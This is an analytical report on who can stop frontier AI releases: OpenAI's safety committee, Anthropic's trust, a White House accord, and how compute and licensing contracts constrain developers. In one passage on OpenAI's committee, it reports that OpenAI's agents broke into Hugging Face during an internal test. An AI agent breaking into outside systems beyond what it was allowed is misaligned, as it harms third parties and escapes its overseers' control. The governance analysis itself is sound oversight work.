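Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, only the board can reverse the chief executive's decision to release a model. At most companies this safeguard would be largely theoretical, because boards rarely look at individual products. But OpenAI has a board committee that can halt a release. Anthropic has a trust that chooses most of the company's directors, so it can affect a release only through them.

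A company can easily write the power to stop a release into its rules, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether that power would work. It helps to ask whether the body can act without management's consent, whether it sees evidence that management didn't select, whether anyone can remove its members for refusing a release, and whether there is a public record of its having stopped or delayed anything.

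### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, soon after the company began training its next frontier model. OpenAI (2024) announced that four directors would lead it, including chief executive Sam Altman. Five of the company's technical leaders also joined, so most members worked for OpenAI. The committee was to advise the full board, starting with a 90-day review of safety processes.

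That review led OpenAI to make the committee an independent committee of the board in September 2024, according to the company's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman left, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. The committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, but it held this authority "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could delay a launch that the other directors wanted.

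### The attorneys general's conditions

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, each set conditions for not objecting to the change.

Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is below the risk thresholds that would otherwise block a release. The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) are almost identical. The committee could therefore stop a chatbot because it damages its users' mental health, even though this isn't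 one of the severe harms in OpenAI's framework.

The committee's power over what happens before a release is less clear. It oversees safety processes in "model development and deployment", and a contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Read broadly, that right would let the committee refuse a dangerous experiment, but the memorandum expressly lets it halt only releases. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were taking part in an internal test, so there was no release to stop. The contract may settle the question. OpenAI had to give the attorney general a copy, but the memorandum doesn't require the company to publish it.

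The conditions require only modest separation between the committee and the company. The chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever its directors receive. A second nonprofit director had to be off the company's board within a year, but did not have to join the safety committee. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, an Associated Press interview with Kolter (O'Brien, 2025), reported that the other three members "also sit on the OpenAI board", which in context seems to mean the company's board.

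Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. If the four earlier members have all stayed, the committee now has five members, three of whom are probably also company directors. Christiano's appointment, about seven weeks before the deadline, appears to satisfy Delaware, which asked for two nonprofit directors without seats on the company's board. California's text refers to a "current" nonprofit director. If that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano wouldn't count, though OpenAI may have met the condition with somebody else.

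The overlap has some advantages, because a person on both boards knows what the company plans to launch and can argue against a launch at the company's board meetings. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not its shareholders' financial interests. But the same person may approve a revenue plan in one meeting and have to decide in another whether to give up some of that revenue. The legal duty to ignore profit probably helps, but outsiders would struggle to prove that a director had breached it.

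The attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce these terms. Under California's memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides agree in writing. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* noted that both offices reserved the right to go to court. The memorandum gives employees and customers no role in enforcement, so they would have to persuade an attorney general to act. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of over 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, tried this in May 2026. It urged California's attorney general to revisit the deal after new evidence emerged in Elon Musk's court case against Altman, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

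An attorney general would first have to learn that something had gone wrong. California's memorandum provides for regular meetings with the company's senior staff and with the nonprofit's mission and strategy committee, but not with the safety committee. OpenAI must give notice before it materially changes the safety committee's authority, but it has no similar duty to report that management ignored the committee.

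California sued both the foundation and the company in the same San Francisco court in November 2026. The state's two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The case could change how OpenAI tests its models without settling which releases the committee can stop.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

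Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust owns special Class T shares that let the trustees elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the number of directors they can elect started small and grew in stages. The Trust has places for five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and Anthropic tries to keep them free of financial interest in the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who has a background in global health, chairs the Trust. Anthropic has also appointed the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as trustees.

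In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing, which describes the Trust's fully developed powers. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, but neither power concerns a particular model. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported that the Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive and generally has no vote on other shareholder matters.

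Suppose Anthropic's trustees learn on Monday that the company will launch a model on Friday, and they think it is dangerous. They can tell the board and management, since Anthropic describes advising both as part of the trustees' role. If management still plans to launch, the trustees must persuade the directors they elected to order a halt, or replace them with people who will. The new majority could then order the chief executive to stop the launch, or dismiss him. A threat to do this might work within an hour. If it didn't, the trustees would have four days to find new directors and get them to act.

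The Trust is a slow way to stop one release, but trustees who had lost confidence in how Anthropic makes release decisions could change the people who oversee all such decisions. OpenAI's nonprofit can likewise replace the company's directors, but some of the nonprofit's directors would be voting on their own seats.

The founders hold most of the remaining voting power. Founder LLC has a single share worth 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the seven co-founders decides how to use it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* pointed out that investors who buy ordinary shares therefore can't outvote either the founders or the Trust. This protects a cautious board from impatient shareholders, but only the Trust protects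 it from impatient founders.

The Trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so the company need not have an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). She is the chief executive's sister. The Trust still elects its own directors, so how much this matters depends on whether the committee influences whom the Trust considers.

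According to the prospectus, if the Class T share disappears or passes to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But those provisions require directors to balance several interests, including those of shareholders, so a board could use them to defend either a launch or a delay.

Anthropic's warnings to investors may do more for safety in practice. The company told them that it might delay or abandon opportunities in pursuit of its public purpose, even if this reduced near-term shareholder value. Directors who postpone a launch can now point to the prospectus if a shareholder objects.

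### The committee promised at the White House

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord promises four layers of oversight at each company: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from the internal team and the evaluator, and must make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

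Under the accord, companies promise to have a committee supervise repairs, but not to give it the power to stop a release. If a committee concluded that delaying a launch was the only adequate repair, a company that took the accord seriously would let it insist on the delay. Another company could keep the promise with a committee that reads the reports and asks for an update at the next meeting.

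The accord is voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing at that point giving the group a role in enforcing the accord. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the group adopted its charter in mid-October.

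The companies' clearest follow-up concerns outside evaluators. ITPro reported that OpenAI linked its agreements with four evaluators to the accord. OpenAI already had a board committee that fits the description. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. There is little public sign that the other four signatories have created anything new at board level.

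### Answers to the four questions

| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's Trust | The accord's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it act without management's consent? | Yes, to halt a release | Yes, but only by changing the board | The accord promises no stop power |
| Does it see evidence management didn't select? | To some extent | Uncertain | Yes, if outside evaluators report freely |
| Can anyone remove members for a refusal? | Probably the nonprofit's board | Management cannot remove the Trust's directors | Depends on the company |
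| Is there a public record of a stop or delay? | None known | None known | None known |

OpenAI's committee does best on consent, at least on paper. Kolter described its power more mildly than the memorandum did, telling O'Brien that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request usually needs someone else's agreement. He may have been speaking loosely, since he also said that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had.

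The evidence the committee sees depends largely on who prepares its papers. Under the 2024 arrangements, company leadership briefs the committee on the safety tests for major releases. Members also meet representatives of the safety and security teams, so they may hear about a result that leadership left out. A committee with its own staff could examine the raw results. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and one of OpenAI's sharper critics, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire people. OpenAI chose the four outside evaluators but not their findings, so they could also help if the committee receives those findings before management summarises them.

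Less is known about what Anthropic's trustees see. *The Filing*, on the anonymous blog thesythesis.ai, claims that they can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. If so, they can check what management tells them, though a review that took several weeks would be of little use when a launch is only days away.

California's memorandum protects the members of OpenAI's committee from removal less than its detail suggests. It named Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but didn't guarantee that he would keep the position. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before changing the committee's authority, but replacing a stubborn member wouldn't change that authority. The nonprofit's board presumably has the power to replace members, and Altman couldn't dismiss Kolter by himself.

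Anthropic's founders have no vote on the board seats that the Trust fills, so they cannot vote out a director in one of those seats for opposing a launch. The trustees' own job security depends on the trust agreement, especially on who can amend it.

All three are weakest in what they make public. When O'Brien asked whether OpenAI's committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. OpenAI didn't credit the committee when it wrote in November 2026 about holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. There is also no public sign that the Trust asked for Anthropic's delay that month.

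### Whether unused powers matter

A committee that has never refused a release may still influence what gets released. A chief executive who expects the committee to refuse a model has good reason to fix the model first or not propose it, so a committee that works well may never have to refuse anything.

Some invented figures show when this holds. Suppose Halyard, the imaginary developer, could earn an extra $200 million by launching a model a month early with half-finished safeguards. If its committee refused, Halyard would lose $800 million through a longer delay and damage to its reputation. With a chance *p* of refusal, the expected gain from attempting the early launch is 200(1 − *p*) − 800*p*, or 200 − 1,000*p*, in millions of dollars, which is negative when *p* is above 20%. A chief executive who puts *p* at 30% won't try, so the committee never has to act. If he puts it at 5%, he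 expects to gain $150 million by trying.

An unused power restrains management only if management believes the committee would use it. The committee's secrecy doesn't prevent this, because if Kolter's committee has privately demanded delays, OpenAI's managers know about them even though the public doesn't. Appointments can also affect this belief. Christiano wrote when he joined that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Managers who read that would probably think the committee more likely to use its power.

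Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise letters urging the attorneys general to block the company's restructuring, still counted the committee's authority to halt a deployment among the deal's "silver linings", Obsolete reported.

Sceptics reply that outsiders cannot tell a respected committee from a compliant one, because neither may have any interventions on record. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Calvin thought the commitments could be "a really big deal" or just "words on paper".

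The dismissal of Altman in November 2023 supports the sceptics. OpenAI's board used the strongest power a board has, but he was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. They had the legal authority to dismiss him, but not enough support among staff and investors to make the decision last. The dispute wasn't about a particular release, and two attorneys general now back the committee's powers. Still, the episode suggests that a formal right to refuse is less effective when the people affected by the refusal oppose it.

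Refusing a release also costs more than it used to. A committee that was willing to hold up a minor model in 2024 might hesitate over a flagship that brings in much of the company's revenue. Anthropic's directors oversee a company with over $800 billion in commitments for data centres and computing, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Even an unpublished record of holding up small releases would therefore be weak evidence that a committee would hold up a large one.

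In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His own committee doesn't yet meet that standard. The deterrence argument may well be correct, but outsiders can't check it, because only OpenAI's managers and the committee's members know how often the committee has asked for a delay and what happened when it did.

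## How compute contracts and licences bear on a release, and what stays secret

A board committee may halt the release of a model that the company has already promised to someone else. Frontier developers book computing power years ahead, often from companies that also sell their models, and they license those models to partners for long periods. These contracts can make a delay expensive, and some limit the developer's control over the decision. Outsiders know a fair amount about the sums involved but very little about the terms that would matter in a safety dispute.

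### Who approves the deals

OpenAI names the Safety Advisory Group that reviews its models, and Anthropic's policy has given a named officer a part in the decision. Neither company seems to have named a group that approves compute purchases, cloud distribution and licences. Their boards presumably approve the largest contracts, and chief executives take part directly. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* relayed a report that Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had personally negotiated the latest changes to their agreement. Altman can also reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so he has a part in both commercial and safety decisions at OpenAI.

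Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides that compute among training, research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Whoever decides the division influences how soon a new model is ready and how many people can use it. The company also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it commits to the hardware for a model well before anyone can test whether the model is safe.

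*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that a record of who decided must include the earlier ones that made it inevitable. Its examples are technical, such as which evaluations a company ran and which incidents it classed as minor. Signing a ten-year compute contract seems to be another of these earlier decisions.

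### Terms that can affect a release

Suppose Halyard, the imaginary developer, signs a ten-year contract with a cloud company. Halyard must pay for at least $10 billion of computing a year, whether or not it uses it. The cloud company may sell every new Halyard model and gets each one before any other cloud does. Its engineers receive a copy a month before launch to prepare. The cloud company runs the models on its own servers and has 30 days to remove one if Halyard asks.

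Two weeks before a launch, Halyard's reviewers find that the new model is dangerously good at cyberattacks. The cloud company's engineers have already had it for two weeks. Halyard may still have to hand over the finished version unless the contract makes an exception for models that fail a safety review. Halyard might prefer to start with a small trial on another cloud, where its own staff can watch every request, but the cloud company has the right to offer the model first. If Halyard discovers the danger only after launch, customers could keep using the model for another month.

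Each of these terms has an ordinary business purpose. A supplier needs guaranteed income before it builds a data centre. Early access can also help safety, because a host can't test or filter a model it hasn't seen. The important question is whether the terms include an exception for safety, and companies rarely publish that kind of detail.

### Anthropic's compute commitments

Anthropic gave the fullest public figures on compute contracts in the filing it amended on 10 November 2026, shortly before its stock market listing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that the company disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to 30 September 2027. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s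 IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported that about half of the $900.9 billion is due through 2030, and that there is a further $150 billion to $175 billion without fixed dollar commitments.

It is harder to tell how much of this binds Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report on an earlier, confidential draft. That draft gave a total of at least $518 billion, about 80% of which Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. Press accounts of individual contracts don't always agree. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* describes about $114.5 billion with Google as money Anthropic has committed to spend, while Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* describes the same sum as a maximum. The difference matters for a release decision because a company can spend less than a maximum when its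 sales disappoint.

At least one contract may be much easier to end. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, reported a compute agreement worth $1.25 billion a month with xAI, SpaceX's AI business. InterCapital reported that either side can leave what appears to be the same agreement on 90 days' notice. Both are investor sites, so this needs better confirmation. If this is right, Anthropic could leave after paying for three more months, or roughly $3.75 billion. But xAI, which develops rival models, could withdraw the capacity on the same notice.

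Other partners also have mixed interests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* lists Amazon and Google as investors in Anthropic that also sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it. Microsoft also sells Anthropic computing power, resells Claude and competes with it, and Observer counted it among the partners due to buy shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Such a partner might press for an early launch because it earns a share of the sales, or it might equally welcome a delay to a model that competes with its own.

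### The cost of a month's delay

*Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*, from the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Annualized revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. The number remains unconfirmed. Anthropic left its own figure blank in the October version of the filing, according to Kahawatungu.

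The claimed annual rate of $81 billion is plausible on a rough check against the filed accounts. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months, which leaves about $16.9 billion for the third quarter, an annual rate of about $68 billion. To match the claim, monthly revenue would have to rise from an average of $5.6 billion in the third quarter to $6.75 billion by October. Revenue had already grown by about 46% from the second quarter to the third.

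Now assume that a new model would add 10% to revenue from its first day on sale, and that a month's delay loses those sales for good. The 10% is invented. The loss is the annual revenue times 10%, divided by twelve:

- at $81 billion a year, about $0.7 billion;
- at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion, a little under $0.6 billion.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for serving customers, partner fees and marketing. If the new model earned the same margin, a delay that cost $0.7 billion in sales would reduce profit by about $0.45 billion. The loss would be smaller if customers waited for the new model or bought more of the older ones in the meantime. It would be larger if they moved to a rival and stayed there, or if the delay also pushed back every later model by a month.

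The compute commitments hardly affect the comparison of launch dates. Anthropic owes an average of $5.9 billion a month over the year to September 2027 whether it launches in March or April, so the payment is the same for both dates. Prepaid computing makes a launch slightly more attractive, since serving the new model then costs almost nothing extra, but serving costs are already only about 15 cents in the dollar.

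Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the capital behind these agreements "bets on speed" and so will prevent the companies from slowing down. This looks too strong over one month. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic still had $131 billion on hand, and the company expected another $84.6 billion from selling shares. The Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. Most of these agreements were presumably already in place by then.

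The argument that compute contracts push a company to release models is much stronger over several years than for a single release. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice its annual revenue at the second-quarter pace. The people who approve releases know that a company with those obligations can postpone one model but could hardly go three years without a new one.

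Pausing training may cost a developer less in the short run than people expect, though it would hurt the developer later, when a rival had the better model. Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Anthropic also told investors that demand exceeds the compute it has, so if it stopped a training run, it could probably sell some of the freed capacity to waiting customers.

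### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft and OpenAI have published summaries of their agreement, which is more than most partners disclose, but the full contracts remain private. Their partnership began in 2019, and Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026).

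Under the October 2025 terms, as Microsoft (2025) summarised them, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and OpenAI had to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue, until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim.

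The panel dealt with a conflict of interest. OpenAI could have gained by declaring AGI early, since this would eventually have ended the payments, and Microsoft could have gained by denying it. The panel's finding would have changed what each company owned and earned, but the panel was not a safety review body, and the published terms gave it no power to stop a model, however dangerous.

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in April 2026. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft was concerned this would breach their contract. According to Microsoft (2026), under the new terms its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell through any cloud. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. These payments are capped and "independent of OpenAI's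 technology progress".

The Decoder reported that the AGI clause is gone, and Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights* reported that OpenAI can no longer end its payments by reaching AGI. Microsoft's April summary doesn't mention the expert panel, so it is unclear whether the panel still has a role. The change probably helps safety a little, since the payments no longer depend on how the two companies describe a model's abilities.

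OpenAI's products must still "ship first on Azure", Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. This need not affect safety if "ship" means general sale, but if it includes limited trials, OpenAI may have to involve Microsoft when OpenAI knows least about the model. OpenAI's safety reviewers might want to run such a trial only on servers that OpenAI controls, and it is unclear from the summary whether they could.

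Microsoft may also have rights to models that OpenAI decides not to release. The October 2025 terms gave it rights to OpenAI's research until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft's summary of the terms included "models intended for internal deployment or research only" in that research, so Microsoft might have been entitled to a model that OpenAI kept from the public. The April summary covers only "models and products" and leaves out research. The right may have ended, or the companies may not have thought it worth repeating. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Microsoft was entitled to a copy.

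The licence also affects whether OpenAI can publish model weights, a step that cannot be undone. Microsoft's 2025 summary announced that OpenAI "is now able" to publish the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria, which implies that the earlier commercial contract had restricted this. The summary did not give the criteria, so they could be a safety limit or a way to protect the value of Microsoft's licence.

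The 2025 terms mentioned safety once, in a provision that Microsoft's rights would include models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". The summary does not specify who decides what is appropriate, or what happens if OpenAI's reviewers and Microsoft's disagree.

### The joint safety board and the test in India

The two companies once had a body for such disagreements, the joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described to the British government. Its procedures dated from 2021. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before a partner put it into a product. Staff from both companies wrote up the risks they had found, the tests they had run and how they had responded to the results. Microsoft then separately reviewed its own product.

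In principle, this is a sensible way to review a model that two companies will sell, because the developer knows the model best and the distributor knows how customers will use it. Microsoft's account doesn't explain how the board voted or what happened in a tie, and neither of the later summaries of the partnership mentions the board.

In the joint board's best-known case, Microsoft apparently tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* attributes this finding to a New Yorker investigation, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Microsoft reportedly ran the test quietly and against OpenAI's advice.

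Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, supported part of this account in sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reported her saying that test versions had gone out in India through the Microsoft partnership without initial safety or board approval, and that she considered this a sign that OpenAI was not upholding its safety processes. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that the episode was also one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in 2023.

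The accounts differ on who was responsible. In the New Yorker's version, OpenAI objected and Microsoft ignored the objection, whereas Campbell blamed OpenAI for the launch. Both could be right if OpenAI advised against the test and then did little to prevent it. Microsoft's public explanation was much less specific. In 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. That statement neither confirms nor rules out a test of GPT-4 two years later.

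Microsoft's 2023 document listed GPT-4 among the models that the joint board had reviewed. This can be true even if the test in India came before the review. But Microsoft described the rule, gave GPT-4 as an example of its use and left out the test, so a reader would have assumed that the procedure had worked.

If the New Yorker is right, the joint board failed because Microsoft had the model and the customers, so it could start without anyone's cooperation. A joint board can stop a partner in that position only if the contract makes the board's approval a condition of using the model and penalises going ahead without it. It is not publicly known whether the 2022 contract did either.

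### Models on other companies' servers

On 13 October 2026, the House of Commons business committee questioned executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish report on the hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic explained how they would respond if British intelligence or the government's AI Security Institute warned them that a model was dangerous. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company could pause the model's deployment or training, or decide not to release it, provided that it controlled the model, which it doesn't always do when somebody else makes the model available. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if it saw convincing evidence. Both men said that their companies' response would depend on who was hosting the model.

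Duff Gordon may have been thinking partly of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can run. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so Booth-Smith was presumably thinking of cloud partners.

This limits the power of the two companies' boards to stop a model. California's agreement with OpenAI lets the Safety and Security Committee halt a release, which should be enough before launch. Once a partner is running the model, the committee can only order OpenAI to ask the partner to remove it. For that to work, OpenAI needs a contractual right to make the request, the partner must be obliged to act quickly, and OpenAI needs some way to check that the partner has switched the model off.

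The British government couldn't block a release either. Henry de Zoete, who directs the AI Security Institute, told the same committee that the institute "doesn't say yes or no to any model", according to Infobae's Spanish-language report *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). He accepted that it cannot stop a company from releasing a model the institute considers dangerous.

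Developers can withdraw a model in practice. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, reported that Anthropic pulled its newest models, Mythos and Fable, in June 2026 after the US government placed an export control order on the company. But partners had good reason to respect a government order whatever their contracts required. They might be slower to drop a profitable model if only the developer's safety staff were worried about it.

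It is far easier to hold a model back than to withdraw it after release. Duff Gordon cited GPT-6.1 Astra to MPs as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. OpenAI held the model back before customers had it because, Duff Gordon said, it "didn’t refuse enough".

### What a listed company may leave out

A company that sells shares to the public in the US must file its material contracts with its registration statement, under Item 601 of Regulation S-K, a disclosure rule of the US securities regulator, the SEC. It can generally leave out contracts made in the ordinary course of business, unless it depends on them substantially.

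A company can also redact passages of a contract that it does file, if they are not material and are of a kind the company treats as private or confidential. It has to mark each redaction, and the regulator's staff can ask to see the full text. Since 2019, companies have been able to redact without getting permission first.

In securities law, "material" means important to a reasonable investor. Halyard's contract gives the cloud company 30 days to remove a model. A month of sales from one partner might be trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so its lawyers could honestly conclude that the clause is not material. For someone worried about a model that can break into hospital computer systems, the same clause might be the most important one in the contract. The rule is meant to protect investors and does so reasonably well, but nobody designed it to show whether a developer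 can stop its own model.

Companies often leave numbers blank in early versions of a filing and fill them in before the sale, so not every gap is a redaction of this kind. IBTimes UK described the total of Anthropic's commitments as redacted in the October filing, and the company published it two weeks later. Drafts can stay confidential for longer. Anthropic submitted its first one confidentially, as the rules allow, and none of it was officially public until October.

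OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. Tom's Hardware reported that the company had also filed confidentially, but that Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026. For now, most of what investors officially learn about OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft comes from Microsoft's accounts, which give totals.

### Testing the case for secrecy

The public record does not show whether OpenAI had promised GPT-6 Astra to Microsoft or another partner by a certain date when it released the model in September. OpenAI took several weeks over its safeguards, which would look more impressive if it had let a deadline pass in that time and less impressive if a deadline was still approaching. It is also not public whether OpenAI could have removed the model from a partner's cloud within a day, or whether any partner saw the safety evidence first and had a say in the timing. The same questions apply to Anthropic's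 delays in November, when a partner may have had a right to compensation or no rights at all.

The companies have legitimate reasons to keep contracts private, though these justify secrecy much more for some clauses than for others. A supplier that knows what its rival charges can adjust its own price. A detailed account of where a model runs would help anyone who wanted to steal its weights. A developer that published a contract without the other party's consent might also break its agreement with that party.

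| Clause | Best reason for secrecy | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computing | Other suppliers and customers would use it in bargaining | Well, and safety rarely depends on the exact price |
| Location and layout of the servers | It would help thieves and attackers | Very well |
| Minimum purchase | It shows how badly the developer needs the supplier | Partly, since Anthropic has published its total |
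| Delivery date for a new model | Rivals could time their own launches | Well before launch, poorly afterwards |
| Early access | It may reveal product plans | Well for dates, poorly for the fact that a partner has it |
| Right to withdraw a hosted model | Customers might fear losing the service | Poorly, since they carry that risk anyway |
| A partner's say over a release | It could embarrass either company | Poorly |

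The delivery date is the hardest case. A competitor that learned of a March deadline could rush out its own model in February, which might make everyone less careful. But a company could keep the date secret and still disclose whether a failed review suspends the deadline, which is the useful fact for safety.

The strongest worry about disclosing a developer's right to withdraw a model is that customers will build on a rival's service if they learn that the model can be removed overnight. But Anthropic has already warned investors that it may have to withdraw models after release, so a careful customer knows about the risk, though not how quickly a withdrawal could happen on a particular cloud.

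Microsoft and OpenAI have also weakened the general argument for secrecy by disclosing when the licence expires, whether it is exclusive, how long the payments last and which cloud gets new products first. These terms are commercially sensitive, yet publishing them did no obvious damage to either company. It is hard to see why publishing a sentence on who can withdraw a model for safety reasons would do more harm.

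Contract terms don't always stay secret, because either party may disclose them. Augment reported that SpaceX's filing revealed Anthropic's agreement with xAI while Anthropic's own filing was still sealed. SpaceX's filing included the monthly price, the kind of detail companies have the strongest reason to keep secret.

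## How to separate safety review from commercial decisions

A developer that has promised a model to a partner by 1 June will struggle to keep the deadline from influencing its safety review. One remedy is to have different people assess safety and make the commercial decisions. The company then has to decide how independent the two groups should be and who has the final say when they disagree.

### Four ways to divide the work

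A single committee weighs test results, revenue and deadlines together. With a safety gate, the commercial committee (which approves prices, partners, compute purchases and licences) may discuss terms for a model only after the safety review body has passed it. With parallel committees, the safety and commercial groups work at the same time, and the board of directors settles their disputes. The last option is to give a body outside the company, such as a regulator, the power to stop a release.

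| | Single committee | Safety gate | Parallel committees | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda | The chief executive, or whoever chairs it | The safety review body, using criteria it fixed in advance | Each committee for itself, and the board's chair for disputes | A law or contract that lists the releases needing approval |
| Who appoints and pays the members | Management, often partly in shares | The board, with pay that doesn't depend on sales | The board for safety, the chief executive for commerce | A government or an independent fund |
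| What information crosses | Everything | Planned users and safeguards go in, a verdict and conditions come out | Written summaries at fixed points | Whatever the company must hand over |
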